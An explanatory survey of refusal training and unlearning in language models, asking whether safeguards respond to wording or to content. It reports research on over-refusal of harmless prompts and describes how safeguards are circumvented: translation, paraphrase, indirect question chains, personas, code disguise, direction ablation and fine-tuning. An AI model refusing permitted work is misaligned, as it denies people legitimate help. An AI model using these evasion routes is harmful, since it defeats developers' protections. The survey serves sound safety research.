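# Request-keyed and content-keyed safeguards in language models

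## Refusal, unlearning and what a safeguard responds to

Developers of large language models try to keep their models from giving out material such as instructions for weapons or private details about people. Two of their methods change the model itself. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material. It is an open question whether either method blocks the content or only certain ways of asking for it. A request-keyed safeguard depends on how a person asks, so another request for the same content can get through. A content-keyed safeguard keeps the model from producing the content however a person asks. These labels are descriptive rather than established terms. Most papers speak of suppression, which hides content that the model still holds, and removal, which leaves nothing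 to recover.

A developer might teach a model a short biography of Mara Velden, an invented botanist born in Porto, and later want the model to keep her birth city secret. One user might ask where Velden was born, another might ask which city she came from originally, and a third might ask in French. A fourth might never ask for the city, but ask which country she was born in, whether her birthplace is on the coast, and which river meets the sea there. Together, Portugal, the coast and the Douro identify Porto. Even if the model reliably declines the first question, it reveals the secret if it answers the French one.

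### How refusal training works

A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a chat model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones.

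The simplest training examples pair a request with a response. For a harmful request, the response is a short refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make that refusal more probable after the request. The developer also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model trained mostly on refusals tends towards over-refusal. This means it declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In Velden's case, the developer might write fifty questions about her birth city, each with a polite refusal, and mix in questions about her plants with ordinary answers.

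Written pairs cover only the requests somebody thought of, with one reply to each. Developers therefore usually add a stage in which people, or another model, compare two replies to the same request, and training makes the one judged better more likely. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on these comparisons. In the reinforcement learning version, developers first train a separate reward model to score replies, then train the language model to write replies that score well.

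All of this training acts on what the model writes after a given request, so a model that retains the fact that Velden was born in Porto but declines to state it does as well in training as a model that has lost the fact. The examples also don't determine which rule the model learns. Fifty refusals to give Velden's birthplace are as consistent with a rule about the word "born" as with a rule about the city.

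### What unlearning aims at

Unlearning starts from the material rather than the request. The developer specifies a forget set of material to be unlearned and a retain set of material that must stay intact. For Velden, the forget set is the sentence about Porto, and the retain set is the rest of her biography and everything else the model has learned. The standard for comparison is a never-taught reference, a matched model trained without the forget set.

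Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this aim as a minimisation. Let *q* be the output distribution of the never-taught reference, meaning the probabilities it gives to every possible answer, and let *D* measure the distance between two such distributions. Unlearning then means finding the distribution *p*, among those a method can reach, that minimises *D*(*p*, *q*). The unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set and answer everything else as before. The surest method would be to train the reference itself, but this costs too much for large models, so practical methods approximate it, for instance by running the training objective in reverse on the forget set.

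The formula compares only outputs, and some researchers require more. The definition in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) requires that nobody can recover the information by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. Ren and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include a large family of "suppression-intended" methods, whose designers accept that the model may still encode the material. One such method is to fine-tune the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, which is hard to distinguish from refusal training. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write that most unlearning methods for generative models aim to suppress outputs, and that these arguably have more in common with alignment, the training that fits a model's behaviour to its developer's guidelines, than with unlearning. A method's name therefore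 doesn't reliably indicate what kind of safeguard it produces.

### The distinction defined

Let *c* be a piece of content, such as the fact that Velden was born in Porto, and let *R*(*c*) be the set of all requests whose adequate answer would convey *c*. A request may be a single question or a whole conversation. For each request *r* in *R*(*c*), let *u*(*r*) be the rate at which the unguarded model conveys *c*, and let *g*(*r*) be the rate at which the guarded model does. The ratio *g*(*r*)/*u*(*r*) is the share of access that remains under the safeguard. Under a request-keyed safeguard, this share is close to zero for requests like the training examples and rises towards one as requests become less similar to them. Under a content-keyed safeguard, it is close to zero for every request in *R*(*c*).

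The following numbers are invented for illustration. They give the times in 100 attempts that a model conveys Velden's birth city.

| Request | No safeguard | Request-keyed safeguard | Content-keyed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, as in training | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| Same question in other words | 96 | 30 | 3 |
| Same question in French | 90 | 81 | 3 |
| Chain of smaller questions | 80 | 75 | 4 |

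On the plain question the two safeguards look identical. In French, 81 of 90 successes (90 per cent) survive the request-keyed safeguard, while about 3 per cent survive the content-keyed one. Averages can hide this difference. Suppose a test of 100 requests has 97 plain questions and one request of each other type. The request-keyed safeguard then lets the city through 3.8 per cent of the time and the content-keyed one about 2 per cent, so the two would seem to perform about equally well. But a person who wants the city needs only one type of request that works, so the worst result for any type matters more than the average.

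The column without a safeguard helps avoid a different mistake, which is crediting the safeguard when a model might have failed the French question anyway because its French is poor. A content-keyed safeguard only needs to reduce correct answers to the rate of a reference model that was never taught the fact. That rate is slightly above zero, because such a model would occasionally guess Porto.

Real safeguards lie between the two columns, and where one falls can depend on the test. For example, a safeguard may hold under translation but fail on chains of questions. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists a closely related property, "generalizability", which is whether the effect of unlearning carries over to other ways of expressing the forgotten material.

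The set *R*(*c*) is fairly well defined for a birth city, but much less so for broad content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character from the training data and still leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. Hazardous science poses the same difficulty, because the line between a dangerous answer and a textbook one is a matter of judgement.

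Their examples also show why "content-keyed" differs from "removed". Removing data from the training set does not guarantee that the content stays out of the answers, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can produce a particular number it was never trained on. Conversely, a perfect filter on every answer would be content-keyed even though the model behind it still held the fact.

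### The classifier in front of the model

In a comment on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a July 2024 LessWrong research note, lead author Andy Arditi suggested how refusal and unlearning might differ. The note is about RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Arditi described refusal as "like an implicit classifier, sitting in front of the model". If the classifier judges a request harmful, the model refuses. A jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer what it would normally decline, flips that judgement, and the capability behind the classifier is still there. In this picture, unlearning interferes with the capability itself, so getting past the classifier gains nothing.

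Arditi offered this as a personal way of thinking and did not know how it related to the consensus use of the terms. Other researchers have reached much the same idea about refusal. Beugin, Pauley and colleagues (2025) observe that alignment embeds a safety classifier in the model that determines whether the model refuses or complies. They try to extract an approximation of this classifier to test how robust the alignment is.

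The account of unlearning is less certain. Arditi was replying to a co-author of the RMU paper who had become unsure whether RMU still counted as unlearning or was better described as "robust refusal". The doubt is reasonable because, according to the note, RMU injects noise into the model's processing in hazardous contexts and does roughly nothing in others, so something in the model must still distinguish the two. Such a method also has a classifier, but one that triggers noise instead of refusal. A classifier in front of the model need not be request-keyed either. If it recognised every request for Velden's birth city, in any language and however indirect, the safeguard would be content-keyed even though the fact remained in the weights. Much therefore depends on what the classifier detects, and researchers disagree about whether that is wording or harm.

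### What the standard benchmarks contain

Most published measurements rest on a few shared test sets, each of which samples only a small part of *R*(*c*).

- AdvBench holds a large number of harmful instructions, with a separate file of harmful text strings; Arditi, in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, grants that it "is not the greatest dataset" and that several later papers criticise it.
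- HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests in several categories, with a standard judge for the replies, so that researchers can compare attacks and defences on equal terms.
- WMDP, as Bogen and colleagues describe it, consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber-security risks, and a fall in a model's score serves as a proxy for the loss of hazardous knowledge.
- TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors, which researchers first teach to a model and then try to make it forget.

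Results on AdvBench and HarmBench are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model supplied what was asked. The fictional writers in TOFU appear nowhere else, so it is easy to make a reference model that was never taught about them. Shankar and colleagues find that tests built on benchmarks such as TOFU and WMDP measure suppression well but cannot certify that knowledge has been removed. Certifying removal requires other forms of elicitation, which means any attempt to get a model to show what it knows or can do, including by working on its internals.

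### Hosted models, open weights and deletion requests

How much the difference matters depends on how people can access the model. With a hosted model, users exchange text with it while the company keeps the weights. The company can also add other safeguards, and Bogen and colleagues describe three: input filters that stop a prompt before it reaches the model, output filters that check the answer, and a system prompt that adds standing instructions to every conversation. A request-keyed refusal can be useful here because it is not the only safeguard. Shankar and colleagues judge suppression sufficient against casual extraction from a hosted model, but not against a determined person who searches systematically for a prompt that works.

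With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it without the filters and change it. The set *R*(*c*) then no longer covers every way to obtain *c*. A safeguard might hold against every possible request and still fail after a little fine-tuning. Shankar and colleagues argue that only equivalence to the never-taught reference offers protection at this level of access, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. Services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model give an intermediate level of access. The RMU author in the LessWrong thread explained that the paper was mostly meant for this setting, where the provider can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning.

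Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Bogen and colleagues note that it is still debated whether this right extends to trained models. Ren and colleagues think that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, whereas suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. The law also treats deletion as all or nothing, but Barez and colleagues point out that deletion from a model comes in degrees.

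Practice so far leans towards suppression. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* treats an erasure request as a request to keep certain information out of ChatGPT's responses. The company promises nothing about the weights and does not explain how the block works, so it is unclear whether the block would also apply to a translated question. Removing the information from the weights would not be enough to keep it out of responses, because ChatGPT may also search the web and repeat what it finds.

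European regulators seem to expect something similar. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, treat it as an added privacy risk if a model memorises and reproduces personal data. According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board acknowledges that developers cannot currently easily make a model unlearn what it has learned. The law firm Baker McKenzie picks out several measures from the draft, including stronger output filters and "restrictions on prompts or functionalities", and restrictions on prompts are request-keyed.

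Some complaints do not fit the idea of removal. The privacy group noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to act after ChatGPT falsely accused a user of murdering two of his children. The group wants OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. The accusation may not have appeared in any training document, so there may be no forget set to specify, and changing the model's behaviour is the only available remedy.

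The standard for erasure could be stricter where the data were in the training set. Rijo (2026), in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*, reports an adviser's opinion to the EU's Court of Justice that striking through an entry in a church register does not erase it if the entry remains legible. The opinion is not a judgment, and it concerns a record of baptism, not a language model. If the court agreed and later applied the same reasoning to models, a company that had only taught its model to decline requests for the data would struggle to show that it had erased them.

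## The view that refusal responds to wording

Some researchers think refusal training mostly teaches a model to react to surface features of a request, such as its vocabulary, sentence form or layout, that happen to accompany harm in the training examples. Refusal would then be request-keyed, and in Mara Velden's case the model would have learned to react to the word "born" and not to the city.

### Why training might favour a rule about wording

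The argument begins with the training data, where harmful examples often share words and sentence patterns that harmless ones lack. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that the safe prompts used to train WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful prompts, tend to be questions, while the harmful ones tend to be commands. The question mark and the words "I", "what", "how" and "can" are the five items most strongly tied to the "safe" label.

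Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's replies are from the desired ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the loss for refusal training as

*L* = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer),

where ℓ is the loss on one pair and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. If one word separates the two groups of requests, a model that refuses whenever the word appears can do as well on this loss as a model that identifies what the user wants. Only a harmless example with the word, or a harmful one without it, would count against the simpler rule.

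Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state this view as a condition on the data. Let *z* be the label of a prompt *x*, φ(*x*) a surface feature such as a particular word, and *I* mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They expect a model to rely on the surface feature when *I*(φ(*x*); *z*) is much larger than *I*(intent(*x*); *z*). Taken literally, this condition cannot hold if the labels correctly record intent, because intent then determines the label completely. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that surface features are easier to learn.

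Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) supply that premise in *DeShortcut-Align*, appealing to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to pick up simple features before complex ones. They followed a reasoning model through reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps the reward rose quickly, while safe behaviour came to depend on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Between steps 40 and 100 that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as a shift towards alarming words. After that the reward was close to its maximum, so little training signal remained to teach the model about intent. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because they measure overall behaviour and not the rule behind it. When Liu and colleagues added harmless requests containing the same sensitive words and trained the model to make the same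 decision whether or not the template was hidden, over-refusal fell by more than 58 per cent.

An experiment that changes only the training replies gives more direct evidence. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock sentence that declines and a rationale that explains why. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary instructions. When the replies contained both parts, the model later answered 39 per cent of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. When they contained only the rationale, it answered 71 per cent. In both cases it complied with only 2 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. A stock opening that merely thanked the user also reduced the share of harmless prompts answered, from 71 per cent to 44. The uniformity of the replies therefore seems to matter, not just the language of refusal.

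Kim and Kim then attached the stock refusal only to replies whose request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless questions containing it, against 88 per cent with rationales alone, and its answer rate for most of the other test words hardly changed. The effect was less specific to the chosen word in the case of "money". The model's answer rate for harmless "money" questions fell from 60 to 36 per cent when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42 per cent when a different word was chosen. The difference of 6 points is three of the 50 test questions.

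### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Much of the case for this view rests on over-refusal. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a student's question about how not to "bomb" a test at school. The accompanying paper attributes refusals of such prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model's refusals depend too heavily on particular words. Greater general ability did not prevent this, since the Llama 2 models tested refused more of the harmless prompts than Mistral models a tenth of the size.

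Models still refuse harmless requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 per cent of attempts at 12 harmless prompts about biology research. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1 per cent of the full set, which also includes borderline prompts. Framing affected some models much more than others. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent of the set under the standard framing and 87 per cent under one of the alternatives, while Opus's refusal rate varied by no more than 6 percentage points.

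A high refusal rate could reflect the topic of the requests rather than their wording, since a developer might choose to block most of biology, including harmless questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) offers a way to separate the two explanations, using requests from people who defend computer systems. The researchers predicted which requests a model would refuse and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from keywords scored 0.57, while predictions from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a text is about, scored 0.83. Models thus seem to refuse requests that resemble attacks in meaning. This rule is broader than a list of forbidden words, but it still does not depend on what the user intends to do.

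### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to what they call refusal triggers. A harmful training request usually contains harmless parts, such as a place, an object or a plea for help. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the harmless parts can also become associated with refusing. To isolate the harmless parts, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request about theft from an office became a question about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely.

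They then had GPT-4o rewrite these harmless questions at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 changes only the phrasing and keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one element. Level 3 may drop several, so the filing cabinet question becomes a general one about obtaining documents safely in an office. For the test, they took a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed and fine-tuned it to refuse again. The table gives its refusal rates in per cent, with α set to 0.2.

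| Harmless request | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 |
| Level 1: same content, new phrasing | 3.2 | 70.6 |
| Level 2: one element may go | 3.2 | 64.3 |
| Level 3: several elements may go | 2.0 | 45.4 |

Refusal training clearly caused these refusals, and they became less frequent as the questions moved away from the training data. But Level 1, the only level that changes just the phrasing, lowered the rate by less than one point. This is some evidence against the idea that refusal depends on exact sentences. Refusal could still depend on vocabulary, because the Level 1 version of the example keeps the words "filing cabinet", "documents", "legally" and "securely". At Level 3 both the words and the content change, so we can't tell from the drop there which of them matters.

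The internal activations of a safety-trained Llama 2 are consistent with the model refusing questions that resemble the triggers. Among harmless questions from a separate set of user queries, those it refused were closer to the triggers in activation space than those it answered.

If the triggers cause over-refusal, training on harmless examples that contain them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless part of the training data. The Llama 3 model refused 96 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems when trained with the ordinary instructions, and 1 per cent when trained with the matched examples. Attack success on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent, so the model also became somewhat less safe. The researchers detected refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, a crude measure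 whose errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap on the maths problems.

### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words more directly. They added one word to the end of each of 96 prompts, either a harmful-sounding one such as "illegal" or a neutral one of the same length such as "compass". For each pair, they compared the model's internal activations just before its answer began, then averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space. In all eight models they tested, pushing the activations along this direction raised refusal, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

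A word's score is how far it moves the activations along this direction when added to a harmless prompt. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words for their main test model, Qwen3.5-4B. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. The scores also predicted behaviour on new prompts, half of them harmful, that the model refused about half the time. Adding one of the lowest-scoring words cut the refusal rate by 17 points, and adding one of the highest-scoring words raised it by 37.

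A stray word might cause a refusal by making the model mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. When the researchers added ten of the highest-scoring words to harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in nearly all of its refusals. Another result makes misreading less convincing as a full explanation. Zhang and colleagues also inserted unrelated harmful-sounding words into harmful prompts that the model did not always refuse, and kept the cases where the same model, in a fresh chat, could reliably pick out the word that did not belong. Refusal still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on where the word stood.

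Replacing a word with a synonym avoids the problem because the request stays the same. In harmless prompts that the models refused, swapping one ordinary but influential word for a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Swapping a word with little influence changed it by at most 2 points. In harmful prompts, a swap lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. A quarter of those prompts had no substitute word that kept the meaning without a harmful association, which suggests that vocabulary and harm are sometimes hard to separate even in principle.

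These are sizeable effects for one word, but they leave much of the refusal unexplained. The models were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and all the prompts were in English. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so their results do not show that the training created the sensitivity. The experiments by Kim and Kim and by Xue and colleagues provide stronger evidence on that point, because they changed the training and observed the result.

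### The first few words of an answer

As further evidence that refusal is superficial, researchers often cite the finding that safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful answers 69 per cent of the time, but this fell to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase, when its answers were made to start with a stock refusal. The opening has this effect because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

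To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the trained and untrained models at each position *k*. They measured

*D*(π_aligned(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*)),

the distance between the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the request *x* and the part of the answer before position *k*. The distance was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The training methods explain why. People who write example refusals don't start with a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning the model practises on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it almost never gets a chance to learn what to do later on.

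This finding concerns where in the answer the safeguard acts, whereas keying concerns which requests trigger it. A model could recognise every question about Velden's birthplace, in any language, and still act only by making "I'm sorry" the likely opening. Its refusals would be shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense without being tied to wording. The finding does suggest that if such a model fails to recognise a request, nothing later in the answer reliably reacts to the content as it appears.

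Depth also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), between positions 20 and 100, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. A model may also carry information about harm that it doesn't act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens the model's turn is inserted partway through an answer, the harmfulness of the text becomes easy to read from the model's activations, and easier the longer the answer has run.

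A model trained to refuse even after a cooperative opening can still refuse in response to the wrong triggers. Xue and colleagues repeated their test on Llama 2 trained this way, using a method from Qi and colleagues' work. The model refused 67 per cent of the harmless trigger questions, up from 22 per cent before the training.

### The same shortcuts in guard classifiers

Input and output filters are often guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or harmful. Because they are trained only to recognise harm, they are a useful test of whether training on labelled examples teaches a model to do so. Tasawong and colleagues gave two guard models meaningless strings of words typical of harmful training prompts. The more of these words a string contained, the more often the models flagged it, but random words did not have this effect.

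They also tested six guards on six benchmarks. WildGuard's flags were correct 98 per cent of the time on XSTest but only 40 per cent of the time on another benchmark. XSTest's safe prompts, unlike the other benchmark's, contain much the same mix of words as WildGuard's training data. The shortcuts also helped catch harmful prompts. As the researchers reduced the influence of harmful-sounding words, the share of flags that were correct across all six benchmarks rose from 69 to 75 per cent, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 94 to 86 per cent.

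Guards that check answers can also respond to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, report that one guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. They tested six guards on sets of paraphrases. For 36 to 75 per cent of the answers that a guard had confidently labelled unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the label. The figure was below 1 per cent for answers confidently labelled safe. A small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, add that guards can learn to treat the language of refusal as a sign that an answer is safe.

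Some learned cues have nothing to do with meaning. Li and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes. In the training data, the attacks often come late in the prompt. Given two harmless exam questions in a row, one of these models refused the first 6 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent, while adding comparable technical words did not. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that models trained on both images and text can learn to associate refusal with ordinary words such as "share".

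Better training data may prevent some of this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar vocabulary, so that they differ mainly in intent. The guard described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags only 4 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. This result is less reassuring because the guard was trained on the WildGuard data, which matches XSTest in vocabulary.

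### What the view predicts for rewording

If refusal responds to wording, it should weaken as a harmful request moves away from the training examples, even when the content stays the same. How far the request has to move depends on what the model reacts to. If it reacts to particular words, avoiding them should be enough to prevent refusal, and so should translating the request into a language missing from the training data. If it reacts to a looser resemblance to the training examples, as the results on triggers and embeddings suggest, a close paraphrase should have little effect and only a larger change of form should get through. Researchers have tested these predictions by putting harmful requests into the past tense and rewriting their trigger words.

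Over-refusal cannot settle whether refusal responds to wording, because it concerns harmless requests rather than the requests in *R*(*c*) that would reveal the protected content. A model that declined every question about Velden would refuse a botanist's harmless questions, but it would not reveal her birthplace in either French or English. A model that refused only requests containing the word "born" would also refuse harmless questions, such as when her colleagues were born, but it would reveal Porto when asked where Velden came from.

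Both kinds of error can occur together. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models with defensive training wrongly refused 25 to 71 per cent of harmless inputs and also missed 73 to 86 per cent of attacks that lacked the familiar cues. But one kind can also change without the other. Kim and Kim nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that their model answered, while its compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent. The AdvBench requests were plainly worded, so the result does not show how either version of the model would have handled the same requests if they had been worded differently.

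## The view that refusal responds to harm

Other researchers think that a safety-trained model represents how harmful a request is and refuses on that basis. On this view, a model answers a harmful request either because it fails to detect the harm (a gap in coverage) or because it detects the harm but complies anyway (a gap in the link from detection to action). Sensitivity to single words would then be a flaw in a mechanism that mostly tracks harm.

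Refusal that responds to harm should persist when a request is put in different words or translated into any language the model understands well. It would still not be a content-keyed safeguard, because it would depend on the harm in the request rather than the content of the answer. For example, asking whether Mara Velden's birthplace is on the coast is harmless, but the answer helps to identify the city as Porto.

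### Finding directions for harm and refusal

Much of the evidence comes from models' activations, the numbers a model computes at every token and in every layer as it reads a prompt. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The second token comes slightly later because the chat template adds a few tokens to close the user's turn. Models refuse harmful requests much less often without those extra tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

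To find a direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts *D*⁺ and a set of harmless prompts *D*⁻, then subtract one average from the other:

*v* = normalise(mean of *h*(*x*) over *D*⁺ − mean of *h*(*x*) over *D*⁻).

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for prompt *x* at a chosen layer and token, and normalising scales the result to length 1. Arditi and colleagues applied this formula at the end of the whole prompt. Deleting the resulting "refusal direction" stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues applied the formula at the end of the instruction and got a different direction, which they call the harmfulness direction. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

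Harm and refusal go together in most prompts, so these prompts provide little evidence about which of the two a direction encodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. Over-refusal may therefore arise after the model has correctly classified a request as harmless.

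Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which the two directions can produce opposite answers. They ask the model whether a request could cause harm, and it answers "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, it answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it unchanged.

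The change to "Certainly" is the stronger result, because a direction that only produced refusals would not have this effect. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction may push the model towards negative words. Adding it produces "No" even when the request is harmful and the right answer is "Certainly". In the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may indeed work in a shallow way, by eliciting the words of refusal.

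Their results on jailbreaks suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. For some kinds of jailbreak, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

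### Training the two directions together

If models often detect harm without refusing, strengthening the link between detection and refusal should make them safer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HARC*, after studying how three kinds of jailbreak affect the harmfulness and refusal directions. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewriting the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as computer code suppressed both. The rewriting result is hard to explain simply, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

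Chua and colleagues also measured activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harmfulness signal returned strongly for personas and rewriting, and more weakly for code. A model can therefore detect harm in the reply it is writing after failing to detect it in the request.

HARC trains the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Let *p*_harm be the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and *p*_ref the similarity between the activations just after it and the refusal direction. The loss on a harmful prompt is

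*L*_h = max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref),

which reaches zero only when both similarities are at least *m*, a chosen margin. On a harmless prompt it is

*L*_b = max(0, *p*_harm) + max(0, *p*_ref),

which is zero when neither similarity is positive. The same losses apply to the reply, using directions computed from replies. Two further terms teach explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. Nothing in *L*_h makes one signal depend on the other. The link is indirect: training raises both on the same prompts, and the researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps as the model changes.

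The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Kind of attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | After HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B before | After HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 47.0 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 14.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| Disguise as code | 35.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Mean | 43.0 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 13.3 |

HARC also reduced the two models' refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts, from 11 and 9 per cent to about 3 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced mean attack success less than HARC did, to 16 and 26 per cent, and raised refusals of the harmless prompts to 24 and 34 per cent. HARC did better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the paired directions, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that protects harmless answers.

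The harm view would predict the small improvement on code. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies a recognition signal the model already has, and that requests disguised as code produce almost no such signal. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal can't make up for harm the model doesn't recognise. Larger models may miss fewer of these requests, since HARC cut the success rate of attacks using code from 69 to 24 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B.

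The response-side directions were also distinct in all five model families tested, although the separation on the prompt side varied. The researchers did not test attackers who know how HARC works. Someone with access to the weights can undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### Varying harm and vocabulary separately

Harmful requests usually contain alarming words, so an ordinary test can hardly distinguish a model that responds to the harm from one that responds to the words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied the two separately in a pre-registered test, fixing the list of trigger words and the harm labels before looking at any results. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, and Kwon sorted them by whether they contained trigger words. The harmless prompts with alarming words came from XSTest, and those without came from Alpaca, a set of everyday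 instructions. Each of the four groups had 120 prompts.

Kwon also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to score each prompt for harm from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Prompts | Refused (per cent) | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100 | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | 100 | 0.98 |
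| Harmless, alarming | 59 | 0.23 |
| Harmless, plain | 8 | 0.04 |

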